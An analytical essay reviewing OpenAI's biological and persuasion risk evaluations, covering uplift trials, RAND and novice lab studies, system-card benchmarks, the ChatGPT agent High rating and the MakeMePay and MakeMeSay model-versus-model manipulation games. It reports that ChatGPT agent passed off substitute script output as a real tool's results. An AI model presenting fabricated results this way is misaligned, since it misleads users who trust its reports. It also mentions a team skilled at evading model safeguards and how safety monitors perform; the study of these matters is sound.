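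Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The comparison overstates the evidence because the five results, unlike coin flips, aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they could have raised its results on all five tasks.

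On formulation, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus therefore suggested that GPT-4 might make experts four times more likely to succeed. That ratio is based on only five people who reached the cut-off, and if GPT-4 had no effect, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Still, a possible fourfold increase is worth following up, and Marcus was reasonable to complain that OpenAI hadn't discussed it.

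Marcus complained that OpenAI had not said which significance test it used, but the study's appendix names the t-test and the correction.

The words "at most" need separate support, because failing to find a significant effect doesn't show that the effect is small. The footnote provides some, if it refers to the experts and to the same one-sided test at 5%. For their gain of 0.88 points to pass that test, its margin of error must be less than 0.88. The true average gain would then probably lie between just above zero and about 1.8 points, which would mean that GPT-4 did help the experts, but by a limited amount on average. This doesn't settle whether 1.8 points out of 10 would still be "mild", and OpenAI admitted that it did not know what size of increase would be dangerous.

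OpenAI gave the best reason not to rely on statistical significance alone. It noted that common statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, but in tests of model risk a false negative may do much more harm. Missing a danger could mean releasing a model without the protections it needs, whereas a false alarm leads to extra testing. A study that misses most large effects is therefore not much use as a tripwire. In its discussion, the company did give the uncorrected pattern some weight, saying that research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability" to find information about biological threats, a statement that summarizes the results better than the headline does.

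OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Walsh wrote that studies funded by AI companies themselves would continue to face a perceived conflict of interest, and Marcus objected that nobody had peer-reviewed the work. Outside specialists wrote the tasks and graded the answers blind, which makes it less likely that OpenAI biased the scores. The company also published the data and the awkward footnote. The conflict of interest matters more for the study's emphasis, because OpenAI decided which analysis to put first and how to describe it.

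Walsh noted that funding a non-profit or university to run such a study would not give its researchers access to unreleased or modified models. An independent team could not have run the expert half of the study without the research-only GPT-4.

### RAND's teams of mock attackers

RAND, a US research organisation, reported a comparable experiment the same month. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a complete plan within seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three teams had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two language models available in summer 2023, which RAND did not name.

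Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans was a satisfactory basis for an attack.

RAND's study had even less statistical power than OpenAI's. It compared eight teams with four, and by the same kind of calculation it could reliably detect only an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations. The make-up of a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with models but little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third extra team, skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, fewer experts graded its plan, and the score did not go through a discussion stage that had lowered the others by more than half a point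 on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the quality of the plan's biology to careful reading of published research, not to the model.

OpenAI suggested that the research-only model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter individual tasks might explain why it found some benefit and RAND did not. The research-only model seems especially important, because one of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions and the teams using it often went back to Google. The students in OpenAI's study also had to deal with refusals, and they gained only a quarter of a point in accuracy, which is close to RAND's results. The larger gain appeared only among experts whose model did not refuse.

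RAND's exercise was more realistic because its teams had weeks to work and had to produce a whole plan. OpenAI's separate tasks, with answer keys, were better suited to showing which tasks a model helps with. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

### Later trials of novices

By 2025 language models had become much better at answering biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helped people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants without science or engineering backgrounds answered questions from several biology benchmarks, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer coding or problem-solving task each. Some participants had up to 13 hours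 for a problem.

Novices with access to models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks also had scores from human experts with only the internet, and the novices with models outscored the experts on three of them.

This effect is far larger than the one OpenAI found with GPT-4, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often outscored the novices using them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from novices passing on a model's answer, which would help much less in laboratory work.

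*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot study of practical work, run by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group, and staff helped participants who got stuck. The pilot was mainly useful for showing how to run such a study.

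Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off.

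Participants received goals and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The researchers registered this measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

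Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759). The interval is too wide to show whether the models helped, because it includes both a large reduction in success and a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also finished that task about six days earlier on average. Across the trial's four main tasks, a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

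To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from these tasks and a preliminary pipetting exercise. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the models probably did not have a large effect.

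Despite careful planning, the trial had low statistical power, as OpenAI's study did. Its designers had chosen the sample size assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the main sequence of tasks. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

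Both this trial and the computer-based one used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results is probably due in large part to the different tasks. In the laboratory, the models gave novices useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching. Among people who had models, heavier use did not predict success in growing cells.

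Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Novices with more practice at using models, or with specialised biology tools, might do better. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI and other AI companies founded, helped to fund the trial. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

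The trial is directly relevant to OpenAI's risk ratings because its internet-only group fairly closely matches the 2021 baseline in the 2025 framework. The trial was under way when OpenAI, as a precaution, rated ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry. The results do not confirm that such models substantially help novices in the laboratory, but they also do not show that the precaution was unnecessary.

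### No published repeat at the same scale

OpenAI meant its 2024 study to be repeatable. It planned to use the data to work out how many participants later versions would need. It also planned to investigate people working in groups. The company does not appear to have published a second trial of this size.

OpenAI had already explained why such studies are hard to repeat. Participants, software and security are expensive, and the experts alone earned $100 an hour, according to Walsh. Each new round would also teach more people about biological threats, which is why OpenAI had kept the sample small. Automated tests avoid both problems, and the company relied on them heavily in later system cards.

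In July 2024, OpenAI took a step towards testing practical skills by announcing a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to develop evaluations of how scientists could use AI safely in laboratories (OpenAI, 2024). Los Alamos said the first evaluation would measure how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure. The pilot its researchers published in December 2025 instead tested novices using o1, a newer model.

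## Biology and chemistry tests in the system cards

OpenAI ran another trial with human participants for the GPT-4o system card of August 2024. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o. Novices could be given the research-only model, unlike in the earlier GPT-4 study. OpenAI published much less about this trial than about the earlier one. In the system card, it included a chart of pass rates but not the number of participants, and concluded that GPT-4o had not reached the Medium risk level.

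The card also reported one automated result, a score of 69% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge. From o1 onwards, OpenAI relied mainly on question sets like this one. A fixed set lets OpenAI compare one model with the next, but it measures only what a model knows, so the value of the biology ratings depends on how well that knowledge predicts what people can do with the model's help.

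### The question sets and their human baselines

The evaluation most similar to the trials is a set of long-form questions covering the same five stages of creating a threat. The questions are a proxy for the planning an attacker would have to do. Gryphon Scientific helped write them and the marking rubrics. OpenAI graded the answers with a research-only version of o1-preview, after checking its marks against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI reported that o1 did poorly on the first stage, coming up with an idea, but well on the other four, often much better than GPT-4o.

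Scores could vary widely by stage. OpenAI found that before mitigation, GPT-4.5 scored 59% on magnification, 19% on release and 0% on formulation. After mitigation, it scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer.

For o1, OpenAI also had 46 biologists compare the model's long-form answers with human ones. OpenAI picked each human answer at random from the three best that experts with internet access had written in the GPT-4o trial. The biologists preferred the research-only version of o1 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for clarity, and 80% for how easy the procedure would be to carry out. They judged the procedures only by reading them, and nobody tried them. OpenAI did not include this comparison in its later cards for deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 or ChatGPT agent.

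Other question sets test whether a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment as an experienced colleague would. For the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation, and removed the answer options. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added and describes the disappointing result, and the model must explain how to fix the protocol. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience answer the same questions. The published benchmark BioLP-Bench has a similar format, with 800 questions drawn from 11 protocols.

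Another set of questions tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn from colleagues or their own failures and seldom write down. OpenAI and Gryphon designed the questions to be obscure to anyone who had not worked in the field or tried the procedure. They are multiple-choice, which makes them easier than the real problem, since someone working in a lab has no list of options. OpenAI tried a harder version on o1, with 50 open-ended questions drawn from the work of virologists and molecular biologists. The o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 percentage points, but OpenAI treated the result only as context.

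SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong. Some of the questions require the model to interpret images. OpenAI also tested the model on 1,520 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public test of hazardous knowledge.

The table lists five systems' scores on these tests. Where OpenAI's text describes a chart without giving the score, the table shows the range the description allows. Scores marked "about" are calculated from differences OpenAI reported between models.

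| Test | Questions | Human baseline | GPT-4o | o1 | Deep research | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology with images | 350 | 40% (average) | About 41% | 59% | 62% | Above 40% | Above 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | About 16% | About 24% | 28% | 43%, later lowered | Below 42% |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | 38.4% (average) | About 20% | 33–34% | Above 38.4% | Not listed | Not listed |
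| Tacit knowledge | Not stated | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | 69% | 57–80% | 72% | 63–80% | 63–80% |
| WMDP biology | 1,520 | Not stated | Not stated | 86% | 90% | Not listed | Not listed |

Some adjacent scores come from different kinds of model. On ProtocolQA, deep research's 28% is for the version with safeguards, while o3's 43% is for a research-only version that could browse the web. Part of the increase may reflect the change of version.

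### Baselines that models passed early

Beating the average person tested on the virology questions couldn't be a sign of High capability, because GPT-4o already matched that average and OpenAI rated it Low in biology. Scores rose by about 20 points with the reasoning models and then levelled off. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

The tacit-knowledge test had a similar problem. GPT-4o scored 69%, above the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and deep research, which OpenAI considered close to High, scored only 72%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's score used its most common answer over ten attempts, which usually raises scores. Even so, three points is a much smaller gap than one would expect between a Low model and one close to High.

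The baselines also come from different kinds of experts. BioLP-Bench's creator explained in a discussion under the LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that its "experts" were graduate students, because money was short, whereas the original ProtocolQA used scientists with PhDs. When OpenAI wrote that a model had passed the expert baseline on BioLP-Bench, the bar was therefore lower than the word "expert" suggests.

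ProtocolQA left the most room for improvement, and its results were the most sensitive to contamination, OpenAI's term for a model finding an answer online instead of working it out. The private sets avoid this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* put the research-only o3 with browsing just above the median scientist on ProtocolQA. Three months later, OpenAI lowered that score after removing more contaminated answers, which left no model above the median. For deep research, OpenAI had found only a one-point difference between scores with and without browsing, so contamination seemed to matter little in that case.

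OpenAI described the long-form questions as nearing saturation, the point where models score so well that a test no longer separates them. In its text, it supported this by saying that the research-only deep research model scored above 20% on every stage. This is an odd use of the term, because the test could still measure progress on a stage where the model scored little more than 20%, even if scores on other stages were much higher. OpenAI seems to have meant that models could now do something useful at each stage, so the questions no longer offered much reassurance.

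OpenAI gave chemistry far less attention than biology. It used its biology tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, on the grounds that biological threats could do more harm. That priority makes sense, but it means that a High rating in "biology and chemistry" gives little information about what a model can do in chemistry.

### What experts found by working with the models

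Fixed questions cover only what their writers thought to ask, so OpenAI also had specialists use the models. Six biologists used o1 for a week to answer the long-form questions. All six said it sped up their searches, and two said it helped significantly with information they would not have found online. o1 also invented some details. There was no comparison group, so the results show the biologists' impressions of uplift rather than measured uplift.

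Specialists from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the models could help design new threats. With o1, they rated 22 of 34 scenarios as Medium and 12 as Low. They found that deep research reasoned better because it could connect ideas from separate sources, while o1 mostly gathered facts. None of the 31 scenarios with deep research reached High, and its answers were never both new and technically feasible. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported only that no scenario reached Critical, which leaves open whether any reached High.

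Results were less consistent when OpenAI tested models on computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as finding a published genetic sequence or placing an order with a supplier. On the sequence task, the safeguarded o1-preview succeeded 100% of the time and the research-only version 0%, though removing refusals should not make a model worse at looking things up. On the ordering task, the older GPT-4 Turbo with a browser scored 100% and o1 scored 0%. These results probably depended as much on the software around each model as on the model itself. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work.

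To test nuclear and radiological risks, nine specialists held 42 conversations with a research-only version of o1. The final ratings were 32 Low and ten Medium. The specialists had first rated four conversations High, but additional reviewers lowered those ratings. OpenAI found that the model could not meaningfully help with weapons development. It cited its use of only unclassified information as a reason for caution, since this limited how much of the development process it could test.

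### From "on the cusp" to High

In December 2024 OpenAI argued that o1 was not dangerous in the hands of novices because making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skill, which a model cannot replace. If this argument is right, no score on a written test could justify a High rating.

OpenAI had stopped relying on it by February 2025. In the deep research card, the company wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. A separate group of experts still thought deep research would not fully enable an average novice to create one. OpenAI repeated the warning for o3 in April and again rated the model below High.

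In June the company publicized the forecast more prominently. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, though the company gave no date. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* quoted the accompanying blog post, in which OpenAI said that the abilities that drive scientific progress, such as reasoning about biological data, could also help people with little expertise recreate threats.

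According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*, Heidecke was worried about the replication of dangers that experts already understood, not yet about wholly new ones. He also thought that even 99% accuracy would not be enough in this area and that OpenAI needed near perfection.

Within a month of the forecast, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse, run code and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It was the company's first product with that classification (Fortune, 2025). In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued instead that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better, so a model could cross the threshold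 through a series of small improvements, none of which looked important on its own.

OpenAI also had newer evidence from seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity, who each spent three to five hours with a research-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and found it about as good as a specialist on questions that did not require it to act. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill, and some of the model's mistakes could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

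Eight members of SecureBio's AI group also tested the agent. They found it about as capable as o3 except on tasks that required it to find and combine many sources. On ten hard questions of this kind, which o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked those questions to favour an agent that could search, so the result does not measure the agent's overall advantage over o3.

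The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent had been carrying out long searches, but it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two tests then fell below o3's. In another task, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's, which would have left a user who didn't notice worse off than with no help.

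### What it takes to say that a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI was in effect saying that it could no longer rule out High capability. That alone is a very easy standard to meet, because a weak enough test can't rule out anything. The GPT-4 study in 2024 would have missed most large effects on individual tasks, and nobody at OpenAI proposed to rate GPT-4 High for that reason. A precautionary rating also needs some positive reason to think the danger is real. The experts' opinions and the steady rise in scores provided such a reason, although neither measured how much a novice would gain.

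To rule out the danger, OpenAI would first have to decide how much help counts as "meaningful". It would then have to give novices a research-only model, with the best tools and prompting available, and show that even the highest plausible estimate of their gain fell below that amount. Alternatively, it could identify a step that every attacker must complete and show that the model cannot help with it. The hands-on skill argument was an attempt at this second approach, but it fails if a model can teach a novice enough of the skill, or explain mistakes well enough, to make repeated attempts worthwhile.

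A model that scores below experts on a written test may still be dangerous. The High threshold concerns help to people with only basic training, and a novice could benefit from an adviser who is worse than the median scientist with a PhD. ChatGPT agent's score below that median on ProtocolQA was therefore compatible with a High rating. A score above the median would not have proved that the model met the threshold, since a novice may be unable to put good advice into practice.

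OpenAI ran one controlled trial with novices for ChatGPT agent, to test its safeguards. Contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a different known threat. They took one quiz with only ordinary internet resources and the other with the agent as well.

People with the agent averaged 50.5% on the first quiz, and those without it averaged 44.7%. On the second quiz, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the true effect was greater than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. The reverse test, for an effect smaller than 0.6, would give about 0.05 and 0.01, so OpenAI's conclusion that the agent did not have a large effect is fair.

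A moderate effect remains possible. Combining the published margins of error gives a 95% confidence range from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 15 on the first quiz, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on the second. More importantly, the participants used a version of the product with its protections on, so the trial is relevant to what a customer might obtain but provides little evidence about the capability that the rating is supposed to describe. OpenAI did not report a matching trial in which novices used the research-only version.

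The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models and the pilot at Los Alamos did not establish how much models help novices do lab work. OpenAI can use written tests to decide when to start such a study, but the outcome of a physical experiment is much better evidence of whether a model's advice works.

The scores also don't clearly explain why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High but not o3. When OpenAI rated o3 below High, its figures at the time showed the research-only version just above the median scientist on ProtocolQA. When it rated ChatGPT agent High, no model was above the median. The agent did no better on the virology questions, and SecureBio found it similar to o3 on most tasks that didn't depend on searching. The agent's ability to search and combine sources was a real difference. But a cumulative argument can justify a High rating at almost any point in a series of small steps, and OpenAI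 had been saying since February that the threshold was near.

One plausible explanation is that the safeguards were ready. OpenAI wrote that they built on more than a year of work. The first layer of monitoring identified conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether each response was safe to show. On examples chosen to be difficult, this second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material. That was well short of the near perfection Heidecke had called for, although the monitor was only one layer among several. About a third of the material it flagged was harmless, so the safeguards also hindered legitimate biologists. OpenAI planned to give vetted biologists a less restricted version.

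Despite those drawbacks, the precaution seems justified, because a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a "significant step". An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent*, was more critical of OpenAI's security. It said OpenAI should state whether it claimed to have the security controls that a High rating requires, but considered the standard too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

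### High as the normal rating

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High biology rating, explained in nearly the same words. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices, but applied the rating as a precaution. By February 2026, High had become the normal biology rating for OpenAI's leading models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

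While OpenAI's models were below High, a better score could trigger new safeguards. Once those safeguards are in place, further progress does not change the rating until a model approaches Critical, and most of the question sets in these cards were not built to measure how close a model is to Critical. The most relevant test, the search for new threats with Signature Science, depends on expert opinion about designs that nobody can responsibly try out.

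SecureBio has harder tests. Its World-Class Biology test requires knowledge that very few scientists have, and its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. SecureBio separately assessed pre-release checkpoints that appear to be OpenAI's. One of them outscored every model from other companies on World-Class Biology but did not beat the best earlier OpenAI model. A newer model is not always stronger in biology, and a rating that stays at High would not show the difference.

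In June 2026, OpenAI promised broader measurement in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, its plan for using AI against biological threats. One of the plan's five actions is to measure "impact, risk, and resilience", which includes tests of capabilities and safeguards, pilots with specialists, shared benchmarks and measurement of real-world effects. OpenAI wanted evaluation to cover the good that experts could do with a model as well as the harm that others might do, and said it would keep supporting independent evaluations by biosecurity organisations and government AI institutes.

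The commitment matters more now that OpenAI is deliberately offering stronger biology tools. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery, and in May it announced a programme to help trusted developers use it for biodefence. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations showed advanced models could meaningfully assist biological work. This claim is firmer than what it said about novices in 2025, but it concerns legitimate research and doesn't show that an untrained person could do such work with a model's help.

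The plan has no timetable for the measurements and no specified trial, sample size or result that would change a rating. OpenAI promises to publish "high-level findings and methods" where this would not spread dangerous information, which might mean a full study or a paragraph. OpenAI notes in the same document that useful progress in biology depends on physical laboratories and materials. Attackers face those limits too. A study of what novices can do in a laboratory, with a current research-only model and enough participants to detect a moderate effect, would therefore add more evidence than another set of questions.

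## Persuasion tests and their removal from the framework

OpenAI based GPT-4o's borderline Medium rating in persuasion on experiments that measured people's opinions. For later models, it relied mostly on ratings of written arguments and on games between two models. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

### How researchers measure a change of opinion

A typical experiment asks people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, then shows them something meant to persuade them and asks again. A control group reads or discusses something unrelated, because answers can drift even when nobody tries to change them. If average agreement rises from 50 to 58 among people who read an argument, and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect of the argument is 7 points.

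To judge whether 7 points is a lot, researchers need to know what a person could achieve. Anthropic, another AI company, measured this for *Measuring model persuasiveness* by assigning three participants to each claim and asking them to defend it in about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. A model that matches these participants might still do worse than a professional writer, so a claim of "human-level" persuasion depends on which humans the researchers chose.

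A follow-up survey days or months later shows how much of the change lasted. It also helps rule out that people just gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### The GPT-4o experiments

OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text and voice in separate studies. In the text study, it compared how articles and chatbot conversations generated by GPT-4o and articles by professional writers affected opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human articles, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. Three topics, two AI formats and two political groups, liberals and conservatives, would account for the 12.

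Those three wins are hard to interpret because the card doesn't say whether OpenAI counted every difference, however small, or only statistically significant ones. If it counted every difference, an AI as good as the professionals should have won about six times. If it counted only significant ones, three wins are more than chance would normally produce.

For the voice study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured the effect on their preferences between hypothetical parties. It surveyed them again a week later, then played them clips supporting the opposite side to limit any lasting influence.

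| Format | GPT-4o, immediate effect | Human, immediate effect | GPT-4o as share of human | GPT-4o, one week later | Human, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.82% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% | 1.19% |

After a week, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept about 14% of their initial shift, and those who had talked to a human kept about 20%. Both remaining effects were so small that they might have been zero, and OpenAI gave no margin of error for either.

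The GPT-4o system card does not give the thresholds behind its persuasion ratings of borderline Medium for text and Low for voice, but the ratings fit the beta framework, which defined Medium by comparison with typical human writing. GPT-4o's text was about as persuasive as professional articles, while its voice was clearly less persuasive than a human's.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more persuasive in text than in speech. OpenAI asked participants about political issues in the text study and about parties in the voice study, and people may be more willing to reconsider one than the other. It also compared the text chatbot with articles, which couldn't respond to readers, and the voice model with people in live conversation.

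### ChangeMyView and what a percentile means

With the o1 series, OpenAI added tests that it could repeat for each new model. The best-known test uses r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

According to the o3-mini card, OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive replies that people had written, and prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read each post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. After 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile.

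Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* reported that early scores rose from the 38th percentile for ChatGPT-3.5 to the 77th for o1-mini and the high 80s for o1. In January 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. In February, it reported the same range for deep research and said it had not seen models do far better than humans, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

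A percentile is a poor measure of the size of a model's advantage, as an invented example shows. Suppose evaluators give every model reply a 4, and they give 82 of 100 human replies a 3 and the other 18 a 5. The model is at the 82nd percentile, and its average rating is 0.64 points above the human average. If the 82 weaker human replies get a 1 instead, the model's lead grows to 2.28 points, but the model stays at the 82nd percentile.

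The evaluators rated how persuasive a reply seemed, and the people who had posted the opinions never saw the models' replies. The 82nd percentile therefore does not mean that the model changed 82% of readers' minds, or anyone's. The article's headline is also slightly wrong, because OpenAI compared replies, not users, and the same user may write replies of very different quality.

The score could be more or less impressive depending on which human replies were used. OpenAI described them as persuasive, while Ars Technica referred to random humans. Replies that had already earned a delta would be harder to beat than replies chosen at random.

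OpenAI also showed people two short political messages from different models and asked which was more persuasive, as if they were reading both on social media. o1 beat GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, while o3-mini did worse than the latest GPT-4o. By this measure, better reasoning had hardly improved the models' political writing.

### Games between two models

The other two tests replace the human audience with GPT-4o. In **MakeMePay**, which OpenAI released publicly, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target. OpenAI tells the target that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. The con artist then tries to persuade the target to pay. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations and reports how often the target pays and what share of the total $100,000 it gives away.

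In **MakeMeSay**, the tested model receives a codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get GPT-4o to say it without making GPT-4o suspicious. The tested model may not say the codeword first. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, when it tries to guess the codeword. The tested model wins only if GPT-4o said the codeword during the conversation and then fails to guess it. OpenAI runs 32 conversations for each codeword and reports the share that the tested model wins.

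| Model | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMePay: share of money obtained | MakeMeSay: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, before mitigation | 79% | 9% | 73% |
| Deep research, without browsing | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | Below 21% | 72% |

The two MakeMePay measures rank the models differently. Payments to o3-mini averaged about $11, and payments to deep research averaged about $58. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 had developed a strategy of asking for just $2 or $3, which often worked but raised less money in total. A real fraudster might prefer many small payments or fewer large ones, depending on how many people they could reach, so neither measure alone shows which model is the better con artist.

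Scores also depended on the model version. In the deep research system card, OpenAI reported a 62% win rate for o3-mini on MakeMeSay, lower than the 73% it had reported for the version without mitigations. It later described GPT-4.5's 57% as the highest payment rate in MakeMePay, which can only be true if the comparison left out the o3-mini version that had scored 79%.

### How far the tests were from the thresholds

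Using GPT-4o as a fixed target makes the games cheap to run and lets OpenAI compare new models with old ones. But GPT-4o has no real money at stake, can't ask friends for advice, and is trained to be cooperative. A model could improve its score by exploiting behavior specific to GPT-4o, and a person might be easier or harder to fool. OpenAI published no experiment with human targets to test how well the games predict success against people.

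OpenAI labelled both games "contextual", a term it also used for supplementary biology tests. But they were the only persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 card, where OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion. OpenAI had left out ChangeMyView, so the published evidence for that rating included no measurement of people.

None of these tests came close to measuring the abilities that the beta framework described at its High and Critical levels. A model could score at the 99th percentile on ChangeMyView without being a "country-wide change agent", the standard for High, because changing opinion across a country depends on how many people see a message, how often they see it, and whether they trust its source.

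OpenAI recognised part of this problem. In the deep research card, it wrote that the model produced impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, and that an attacker would probably prefer something cheaper, faster and less wordy. The influence operations it had found on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, so it was reconsidering its approach to better assess how people personalise, distribute and present persuasive content over time. It gave the same explanation two days later in the GPT-4.5 card.

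### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in version 2 of the framework, seven weeks after announcing that it was reconsidering its tests. Madry's successor had already left by then. OpenAI wrote there that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and that it believed many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

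The first reason is partly convincing, because persuasion does not directly kill anyone and the financial damage from a manipulated election is hard to measure. But OpenAI had earlier warned, in a passage quoted by Ars Technica, that a Critical model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation states" and could interfere with democracy. Such a weapon could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI may have come to think such a model unlikely, but it did not explain why its view had changed.

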